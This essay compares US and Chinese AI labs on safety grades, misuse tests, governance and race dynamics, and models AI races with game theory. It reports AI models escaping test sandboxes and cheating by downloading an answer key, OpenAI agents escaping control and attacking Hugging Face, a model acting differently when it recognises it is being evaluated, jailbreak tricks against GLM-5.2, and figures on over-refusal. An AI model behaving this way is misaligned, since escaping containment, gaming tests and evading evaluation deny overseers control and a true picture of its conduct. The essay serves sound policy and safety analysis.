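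The best-known Chinese case is milder than recent American ones. According to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), the security firm Frontier Security was testing Moonshot's Kimi K3 in an environment that was open to the internet by mistake. The model found the opening, downloaded the answer key and cheated on the test, but it did not break into anything. In the weeks before, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped from tests and hacked real companies.

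This doesn't show that Chinese laboratories are more careful. The American models were unreleased, or testers had deliberately lowered their safeguards. Kimi K3 is also less capable at hacking. British and American government testers reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it got on average to step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models got to step 28.5. A weaker model has fewer ways to cause an accident, so a Chinese laboratory running models as strong as OpenAI's might have had accidents just as bad.

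Unequal reporting distorts the comparison further. Suppose American and Chinese laboratories each had 100 serious incidents in a year, and outsiders learned of 80 of the American ones and 5 of the Chinese ones. The American laboratories would look 16 times as dangerous, even though both countries had the same number of incidents. Nobody knows the real proportions. Frontier Security saw Kimi K3's escape only because it happened during the firm's own test, and outsiders know very little about what happens inside Moonshot.

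Developers' precautions are easier to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts, including Zeng Yi in Beijing, graded the companies on evidence collected up to June 3, before the attack on Hugging Face. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for three of the areas.

| Company | Country | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
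|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Britain, American-owned | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | China | D- | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | United States | F | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | D- | F | F |
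| Mistral | France | F | F | F | F |

On the underlying scale, where an A is worth 4, the five American-owned companies average about 1.8 and the three Chinese ones about 0.7. The gap between the American companies Anthropic, at 2.66, and xAI, at 0.65, is larger than the gap between the two national averages. Mistral ranks last although it operates under the European Union's AI rules, which are among the strictest in the world. A customer looking for a careful developer would learn more from knowing the company than from knowing its country's political system.

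The Chinese companies do worst where the index rewards publication. None of the three has published a full safety framework or a whistleblower policy, and the reviewers told all three that deferring entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity." The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. It gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to reduce this bias. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, the area that relies most on tests of how models behave.

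No company got better than a D+ for its preparations against the most extreme dangers. The four highest-ranked companies have also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approach certain danger thresholds, and some say their restraint depends on what competitors do. The leading American developers take more visible precautions than the Chinese ones, but they also run the most dangerous systems, and their precautions were not enough in July.

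### What happened after the failures came out

The July attack is evidence of both danger and accountability. OpenAI lost control of its agents and, according to Bonta, did not notice, but many people outside the company were able to respond. Hugging Face was free to complain. METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate, published a detailed report in late August. Fifteen states demanded answers, according to Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Sunday is a Republican and Bonta is a Democrat. Both are elected, so they have a reason to act on voters' worries even if Washington does not.

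The figure of 80 incidents came out because a state official could legally demand information from OpenAI. But Bonta alleges that the company refused to describe the incidents in detail and answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer. The suit may eventually establish whether it did. But Bonta filed it four months after the attack, and a court case can take years, while the companies release new models every few months.

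Employees can learn of a danger much sooner than a court can. In the autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and denied that the firings were about safety or speaking out. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

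Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. A company may have good reasons to protect secrets, and OpenAI has not explained publicly what the three did. Either way, the researchers could publish a letter under their own names, criticize a powerful company and give their side to reporters, apparently without fear of arrest. But they lost their jobs, and colleagues considering a warning of their own will have noticed. The researchers wrote that they feared a chilling effect.

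American law only partly protects such people. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids large AI developers from punishing employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to colleagues responsible for handling them. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. The Future of Life Institute also reports that Meta has been enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which undermines a whistleblower policy that is reasonable as written.

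Anthropic has given evaluators more freedom. It announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff members would have much the same access as employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It compared the evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because bank examiners have legal authority and METR's staff are there by invitation. Still, evaluators who see a system before release can prevent accidents, which judges usually can't do.

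American institutions are thus fairly good at exposing failures but slower to correct them. They work best on accidents whose victims survive and can complain and sue. This is an advantage for learning from small failures before a large one, but only if companies change what they do as a result.

### Rules and checks in China

On paper, China has a binding check before release, which the American federal government lacks. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion. Trump's June order made federal testing voluntary. This is potentially a large advantage for China, because a regulator who can refuse a launch can act before anyone is harmed.

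In practice the check is narrower than it sounds. The 2023 rules require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and much of the testing concerns what a model will say about politics. The rules also exempt research and services that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they would not have covered an internal test like the one OpenAI ran in July. In DigiChina's collection, Xiaomeng Lu writes that China regulates applications but still "imposes modest requirements on foundation models", the general models that companies build their products on. Kendra Schaefer expects Beijing to require more testing of dangerous capabilities before release, but for now TC260's September framework is only guidance.

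A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, a blog post by the company LatchBio, reports that Kimi K3 referred to being evaluated far more often than Claude or GPT models did. If other testers confirm this, passing a Chinese pre-release check would be weaker evidence of how Kimi K3 behaves in ordinary use. American evaluators have the same problem, though apparently to a lesser degree with Claude and GPT models.

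Few people can correct a Chinese regulator's mistakes. Zhou Qiang, then China's chief justice, told judges in 2017 to reject judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. Reporters Without Borders ranked China 178th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025, compared with 57th for the United States. Chinese officials don't face competitive elections, and a province such as Sichuan has no independent attorney general who could sue an AI company like Moonshot if Beijing failed to act.

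The Chinese state can act firmly once it knows about a danger and wants to stop it, but its record in other fields suggests that it may also suppress warnings. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for telling colleagues about a dangerous new virus. They withdrew the reprimand in March, after he had died of the disease. It took an American magazine, *MIT Technology Review*, to reveal in November 2018 that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui was trying to create gene-edited babies. A Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years, a harsher penalty than any American AI executive has faced.

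Open-weight models make up for some of this secrecy. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers, without needing the company's help. Outsiders can't do that with Claude or GPT-6.2. Even with an open-weight model, though, they can inspect only the finished product, and they can't learn from it about accidents during training, secret military work or engineers' concerns that managers ignored.

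### Misuse

American models mostly do better than Chinese ones in independent tests of misuse, with some exceptions. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI gave it, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get around its safeguards. But it never refused on ten tasks that required it to build working attacks on software step by step, with no stated criminal purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. Z.ai had published no results of its own on safeguards.

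CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to win, so its findings need some checking. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and examine it, but CAISI keeps its biology questions private, which makes those results harder to reproduce. Britain's AI Security Institute took part in the tests of Kimi K3, where safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive hacking. Britain is an American ally but has less to gain commercially. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their capabilities, so the results don't show which country's safeguards would have worked better in that test.

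A test from outside government found no simple national pattern. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism reports in CTC Sentinel (2026) on nearly 2,500 answers by 27 models from the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates to requests for help that terrorists could use. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, from a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, and the Chinese company MiniMax came close behind, though neither the United Arab Emirates nor China is a democracy. About a third of all answers gave meaningful help. The test was easy for models to pass because it used single requests with no follow-up, so real misuse could be worse.

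*ELBench* (2026), a set of tests for models used in education, even favors the Chinese side on one measure. The Chinese models refused between 94.7% and 99.7% of risky requests, while the American ones refused between 39.5% and 50.4%. The order largely reversed on resistance to deliberate manipulation, where GPT-5.4 scored 100% and Claude 90.2%, while several Chinese models scored between 40% and 70%. Some of the risky requests are sensitive only in a particular region, so part of the Chinese advantage may come from stricter rules about what a model may discuss. Refusing more might be the safer behavior in a school, but resistance to manipulation matters more against a determined criminal.

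The largest difference is in how companies release their models. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Import AI (2026) quotes the British institute's estimate that recent open models match the hacking skill of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months earlier through most of 2025. A criminal may therefore have to wait only half a year for a dangerous ability to become freely available.

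American companies therefore have the better record on misuse for now. But this advantage comes from keeping weights private and from a few careful developers. It would shrink if American companies published the weights of their best models, as Trump's AI Action Plan encourages, or if Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing theirs.

### Repression at home

China and the United States have very different records on domestic repression. The United Nations human rights office concluded in August 2022 that China's detention of Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim groups in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. The authorities there had used surveillance technology to decide whom to investigate. China tried to stop the assessment's release. The evidence is unlikely to be a product of American hostility, because it comes from the UN and concerns a policy that the Chinese state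 carried out on a large scale over several years.

The American government has spied on its own people too. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed through the press that the National Security Agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the program was illegal, and Congress ended it that year. Snowden still had to flee, and he lives in Russia. But press coverage, a court ruling and a change in the law have not ended a surveillance program in Xinjiang, as they did in the United States.

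The difference could narrow. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was partly about using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and the main obstacle was a private company rather than a law. Anthropic fears that AI will free autocrats from needing people to enforce their orders. If it does, it will do the same for an American president who wants to ignore a court. Today's record is still strong evidence that China is more repressive, but it is weaker evidence of how either government would behave after AI had removed the ordinary limits on its power.

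### Coercion of other states

Democratic institutions protect foreigners less than citizens. People in Iran or Venezuela can't vote in American elections, and American judges have usually refused to rule on whether a war is lawful. The American and Chinese governments have both shown that they will disregard international rulings on matters they care about. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua, and Washington ignored the judgment. In 2016 a tribunal in The Hague rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea, and Beijing called the ruling null and void.

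The United States has used force abroad far more often than China has since 1979, and it has now done so with AI. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticized Anthropic over a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which caused mass civilian deaths. When reporters asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a strike that had reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use had not crossed the company's red lines because a person had made the final decision. If the supplier can't find out how its system was used, voters have little chance of judging that use.

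The institute also notes that American officials accuse leading Chinese companies of military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny. The denials are even harder for outsiders to check than Amodei's answer.

China's shorter list of wars is only modest evidence of restraint, because China has also used its growing strength in ways short of war. It has pressured the Philippines at sea, Lithuania and Australia through trade, and Taiwan with its military. People in Tehran and Taipei could look at the same history and reasonably disagree about which country they would rather see ahead. On this question, the evidence does not clearly support either government's claim.

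### How much worse a Chinese lead would be

Many Americans consider a Chinese lead much worse because they expect Chinese norms to spread with Chinese technology. Bill Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, shares much of this fear in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026). He argues that China is deliberately building AI that serves party authority and exporting "smart cities" designed for surveillance. He also thinks American developers pay much more attention to ethics and safety than Chinese ones do.

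But Drexel doubts that an American lead would spread American values by itself. His main example is the internet, which American engineers designed to be open and hard to control. With help from American companies, China turned its own part of it into a highly effective system of censorship and surveillance. He thinks cheap authoritarian AI could spread around the world even if American models stayed slightly better, because poorer countries would buy what they could afford. American technology can also damage democracy, for example through fake videos and political manipulation. He still wants the United States to compete, but with a clearer idea of what democratic AI is for and with diplomacy on specific dangers.

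The internet is a good but imperfect counterexample to the premise that a technology's home country sets the rules for its use, since American companies did shape what people could say online in most countries outside China. Drexel's argument also depends on neither country gaining a lead large enough to dominate, which is what he expects. Someone who expects superintelligence soon, as Aschenbrenner did in 2024, would answer that the leader won't need to persuade anybody to adopt its values.

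Others doubt that a Chinese lead would be much worse, for two reasons. The first is that the Communist Party has a selfish motive to keep AI under control. It is determined never to share power with a rival party, so it is unlikely to hand power to a machine. This is a reasonable argument about what the leadership wants, but Li Wenliang's case suggests that the leadership might not hear of a danger in time.

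The other reason is that an AI system nobody can control would be about equally dangerous wherever people built it. On this view, the American debate over which country should lead is only about where an accident would happen. The Future of Life Institute concluded that inadequate safety "is a global problem, not a regional one," and gave failing grades to one company each from the United States, China and Europe.

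Much of the disagreement is therefore about which danger is greater. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophic accident has an 8% chance of happening whichever country leads. One person thinks the leading government has a 6% chance of abusing its position catastrophically if it is China and a 2% chance if it is the United States. Adding the two dangers gives roughly 14% under a Chinese lead and 10% under an American one. A second person, who thinks China has a 20% chance of such abuse, would put the totals at 28% and 10%. Both agree that the United States is better governed, but the first thinks a Chinese lead is somewhat more dangerous, while the second thinks it is nearly three times as dangerous.

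### Better government and a safer lead

With the first set of numbers, an American lead lowers the total danger by four percentage points, so the benefit disappears if the effort to get that lead raises the chance of an accident from 8% to 12%. With the second set, the effort could raise that chance to nearly 26% before an American lead became the worse choice. Even if democracies are better governed, the world may not need one in the lead, because that also depends on how large each danger is and how much the effort to get ahead raises the chance of an accident.

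Courts, elections and a free press give good reason to expect less repression by an American government, and some reason to expect it to give up an abusive program once people find out. They offer less protection against a catastrophic accident. OpenAI operated under all of these institutions in July, and its agents still attacked Hugging Face for days. Bonta could sue afterward because Hugging Face and the state of California still existed, which might not be true after a catastrophe.

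American institutions could do more about accidents if they acted earlier. California could give evaluators like METR the legal right to stay, and Congress could require laboratories to prove they can contain their agents before testing them. China could adopt similar rules, and might do so faster through its existing approval system, but outsiders would have trouble checking whether it enforced them. These protections depend on inspections and the power to stop a test, and the United States could introduce them without being a year or two ahead of China.

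## How two such beliefs affect a race

A government that fears its rival's victory has a reason to take more risks to prevent it. When both governments have this fear, they can make a catastrophic accident more likely, even if neither is reckless and no matter which is right about the other.

### Enmity in a model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of this problem, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

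Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In these terms, anyone who makes the danger claim is saying that *e* is high.

A team that cuts its precautions slightly becomes a little more likely to win, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. But it also becomes more likely to cause a disaster if it does win. The team keeps cutting until the gain and the loss balance. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, this happens at *s* = μ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or at total safety if that figure is above 1.

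With two teams and μ at 0.5, meaning that cutting corners matters more than skill, full enmity leads to a safety level of 0.25 and a 75% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 50%, and halving the enmity again lowers it to zero. Armstrong and colleagues found that less enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model.

They also found, to their surprise, that information can increase the danger. If the two teams in the example are full enemies and know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 75% to 83%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay in front. In this case, the leader's safety level equals its margin over the next team divided by the enmity between them, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. That supports one premise of the democratic-lead argument, that a wide lead is safer than a narrow one. But doubling the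 lead makes the leader no safer if it also doubles the enmity.

The model depends on strong assumptions. All teams feel the same enmity, and none would prefer a disaster to a rival's win. The winner takes everything. The teams choose once, and their choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They can't sign a treaty, inspect each other or react to what a rival does. The percentages therefore mean little for the United States and China, but the link between enmity and risk doesn't depend on those percentages.

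### A game between two states

A smaller example with two countries and two choices makes it easier to see how much enmity is too much. All its numbers are invented. Each country values its own lead at 100, a catastrophe at 0 and the rival's lead at *v*, so a low *v* means great fear of the rival. Each can hold back or race:

- If both hold back, the risk of catastrophe is 5%, and otherwise each has an even chance of leading.
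- If only one races, the risk is 15%, and otherwise the racer has a 90% chance of leading.
- If both race, the risk is 30%, and otherwise each has an even chance of leading.

A country that holds back alongside its rival can therefore expect 0.95 × (50 + 0.5*v*), or 57 when *v* is 20. The table gives the expected value of each combination to the country making the choice.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Expected value | *v* = 20 | *v* = 70 | *v* = 90 |
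|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 47.5 + 0.475*v* | 57.0 | 80.8 | 90.3 |
| Race | Hold back | 76.5 + 0.085*v* | 78.2 | 82.5 | 84.2 |
| Hold back | Race | 8.5 + 0.765*v* | 23.8 | 62.1 | 77.4 |
| Race | Race | 35 + 0.35*v* | 42.0 | 59.5 | 66.5 |

When *v* is 20, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 78.2 instead of 57 if the rival holds back, and 42 instead of 23.8 if the rival races. So both race and end up with 42, though both would have had 57 if they had held back. The shared-rule argument is about this same failure. When *v* is 90, each country does better by holding back, whatever its rival does, so neither needs a treaty to hold back.

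A government does best to match a rival's restraint only if 47.5 + 0.475*v* is greater than 76.5 + 0.085*v*, which requires *v* to be above about 74. Each government would therefore have to consider the other's lead roughly three-quarters as good as its own. The American officials who call China a supervillain and the Chinese officials who condemn AI hegemony don't sound close to that view.

If the rival is already racing, the threshold falls to about 64, because a second racer would double the risk of catastrophe. Between 64 and 74, each country wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races. Each then has a reason to commit early and publicly to racing, in the hope that the other will hold back.

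The outcome depends on what the two governments believe, not on which belief is true. Even if a Chinese lead really would be terrible and an American lead fairly harmless, both countries would still race as long as Beijing believed the opposite. Neither government has to believe that AI is safer with its own country in the lead, since fear of the other's dominance is enough to make *v* low.

Changing one government's mind would reduce the risk, but that government would probably end up behind. If China's *v* rose to 90 and America's stayed at 20, China would hold back, the United States would race, and the risk would fall from 30% to 15%. If the world avoided a catastrophe, the United States would lead nine times out of ten. American advocates of a democratic lead are asking Beijing to accept roughly this outcome.

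### What the example leaves out

The result depends heavily on the invented risks. Suppose both governments believed that racing alone carried a 50% risk of catastrophe and racing together a 60% risk. Even with *v* at 20, racing against a rival that held back would bring 46, compared with 57 for holding back. Each would still race if the other did, but would do better to hold back if it saw at least a 48% chance that the other would too. Greater fear of the technology can therefore lead two governments to prefer restraint even if they fear each other as much as before.

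The example also has no outcome in which the countries stay level, the result that anyone who sincerely makes the no-monopoly claim would want most. It treats each country as a single player, although American companies set much of the pace and can race each other whatever the US government prefers.

Real races also involve more than one choice. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), researchers matched people in pairs and had them choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, without knowing when the race would end. A taste for risk alone did not explain the unsafe choices. Players also responded to what their opponent did, feared falling behind and tended to stick with their early choices. This suggests that early moves in a race matter a good deal, and that people who don't enjoy taking risks may still take them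 if they feel they are losing.

Experiments with games of this kind are far from the danger that worries governments. In the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gave to AI language models, an unsafe choice moved a company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, and a race lasted nine rounds on average. A company that cut corners risked losing everything it had earned, but its failure did not wipe out its competitor's earnings. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, might well hurt both countries, which would give each some reason to care about the other's precautions.

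### How fear can confirm itself

The game holds *v* fixed, but in a real rivalry each government keeps revising its opinion of the other, partly in response to measures the other considers defensive. Suppose each country starts with *v* at 80, so both hold back. Washington then limits chip sales to protect itself. Beijing takes this as a sign of how the United States would behave if dominant, and its *v* drops to 70. Racing is now China's best response to American restraint, though neither government wanted a race. This is a security dilemma, and it is hard to escape because each side can cite the other's latest step as proof that its fear was justified.

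In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) describe how this could happen with AI. If the United States pursued AI mainly for military supremacy and political influence abroad, including by stirring up dissent in China, the Communist Party would be more likely to see American AI as a threat to its survival. It might then cut corners on safety, merge China's AI industry into one national champion or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan. Brundage and Werner thought in April 2025 that Beijing did not yet see AI this way. Rendall and colleagues reason similarly when they warn that China may feel compelled to race.

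A milder version occurred in the summer of 2026. According to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, the success of Moonshot's Kimi K3 led to a dispute in Washington over whether Chinese companies had copied American models. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of AI hegemonism. The Trump administration restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots. A Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Xiao worried that "a cycle of escalation" could undermine the talks both governments had promised.

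A security dilemma explains only part of the rivalry, however. In a pure security dilemma, each side wants only to be safe and mistakes the other's caution for aggression. But American politicians such as Mast openly want to hold China back, and reassurance can't remove Beijing's fear of that, because the fear is accurate. Reassurance can correct exaggerated fears, such as the fear that American AI is meant to bring down the party.

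### The exchange of 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to start an official AI dialogue, the first since a single meeting under Biden in May 2024. Four months later, the heads of the leading American companies gave both governments an unexpected opening. On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI models, as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly said they agreed with him. A few days before Amodei's statement, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

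Amodei also argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American national security. Two days later, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound governance of AI (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026). He called instead for open and inclusive development.

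Someone who fears a Chinese lead can sincerely want both countries to slow down. In the game, when *v* is 20 for both countries, each prefers the 57 it gets if both slow down to the 42 it gets if both race, so Amodei's warning does not show that his call was a trick. But it did remind Beijing that many Americans would be strongly tempted to race ahead if China held back. Amodei was also speaking for a company, and the US government was not offering to slow down. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, and the Free Beacon's editors called Amodei the most annoying chief executive in the country. A Chinese official had good reason to doubt that the United States was willing to slow down, though Guo did not try to find out when replying.

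The official talks went ahead despite this exchange. On September 24, China's commerce ministry announced that the two governments had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington the same week, the governments agreed to hold the dialogue regularly, with the next round by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

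*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official announcements together. They are almost identical, except that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls them the AI Dialogue. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the difference is smaller than it looks.

These talks fit awkwardly with China's stated principles. At a press briefing, a reporter said to Guo that a two-country format was closer to the American model of governance and asked whether China had changed its position. Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the "main channel" and that China was also willing to talk directly with the United States (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). A government can consistently want both, but if two powers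 settle the most important matters between themselves, they are doing something close to what Chinese diplomats object to on behalf of other countries.

Bessent set out the American aims on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, and that he said each side should have "no illusions" about their differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Xiao notes that Beijing had asked for substantive technical talks but had not published an agenda, which left Washington to propose most of the topics.

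The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) that Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi asked the two countries to work together on safety and keep AI under human control. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but in the same interview he applied this only to "major" military operations, which would leave out a great deal. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

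Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centers. After the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue. The meeting produced an agreement anyway, so the two sides can apparently cooperate a little during a dispute, at least on a promise that requires little of them.

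### Restraint without trust

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) assumes that neither government will soon change its mind about the other. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own security, whatever the other does, and the two exchange what they learn. American experts could share ways of testing whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade its operators. China could share how it has registered and tested models without greatly slowing its industry. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Sheehan writes, Americans would want even their adversaries to use it.

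Under his proposal, officials only need to judge whether their counterparts understand a danger and have worked on it, which is often clear from a technical conversation. They don't have to believe each other's promises, and binding agreements would be "a bonus". He would also keep chips out of the talks, because he thinks a country that improves safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly. Keeping them out will be harder when the dialogue began inside a trade negotiation, where officials are used to exchanging concessions.

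This could work while both beliefs persist, since even bitter rivals want to avoid a catastrophe that would hurt them both. If better techniques halved every risk in the game, with *v* at 20, both countries would still race, but each could expect 51 instead of 42. That recovers more than half of what they lose by racing, without either changing its opinion of the other. The talks might also convince officials that racing is more dangerous than they had thought, which could make restraint attractive.

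Xiao reports that in July, Hugging Face contained the escaped OpenAI agents with help from an open model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. This illustrates the kind of benefit Sheehan has in mind, and it did not require the American and Chinese governments to trust each other.

The proposal is weaker where safety measures take time. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams give up precautions to move faster, and a better safety technique doesn't remove that temptation. A laboratory might even use the technique to move faster at the same level of danger. Parallel safety will therefore help more with improvements that barely slow a laboratory down, such as better tests, than with a six-month delay that lets the rival catch up. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach may not be enough.

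Sharing knowledge about safety, as Sheehan wants, may also reveal capability, and in the model too much information about capability is dangerous. A government that reports an incident, for example, may reveal how powerful its newest AI system is. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. This modest step would be useful because a country under attack by runaway agents may have only hours to decide whether its rival sent them.

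Other proposals aim to raise *v* by making defeat less frightening. Brundage and Werner want Washington to assure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to undermine the party's rule. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies Armstrong and colleagues' model to companies that promise in advance to share any enormous profits from AI. States could make a similar promise, but the loser would have to trust the winner to keep it, as with the offer to China that Aschenbrenner proposed.

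Inspection is a better substitute for trust. If both countries agree to hold back, inspectors may catch a cheat early enough for the other country to start racing too. When each country values the other's lead at 20 (*v* = 20), a country that cheats gets 78.2 if it goes undetected and 42 if it is caught in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught is above about 59%. If each country valued the other's lead at 60, a 22% chance would be enough. Rivals who fear each other can therefore keep an agreement, but they need better inspectors when that fear is greater.

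Brundage and Werner suggest verifying agreements by tracking the use of computing power. They point to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Large data centers are hard to hide, but computing power is a less reliable measure of AI than an explosion is of a bomb. Brundage and Werner acknowledge how much DeepSeek achieved with few chips. Inspectors would also have to enter facilities that both governments treat as strategic secrets, and neither has publicly offered to let them in. Until one does, the two countries can make a race somewhat safer, but neither has much reason to believe the other will slow down.
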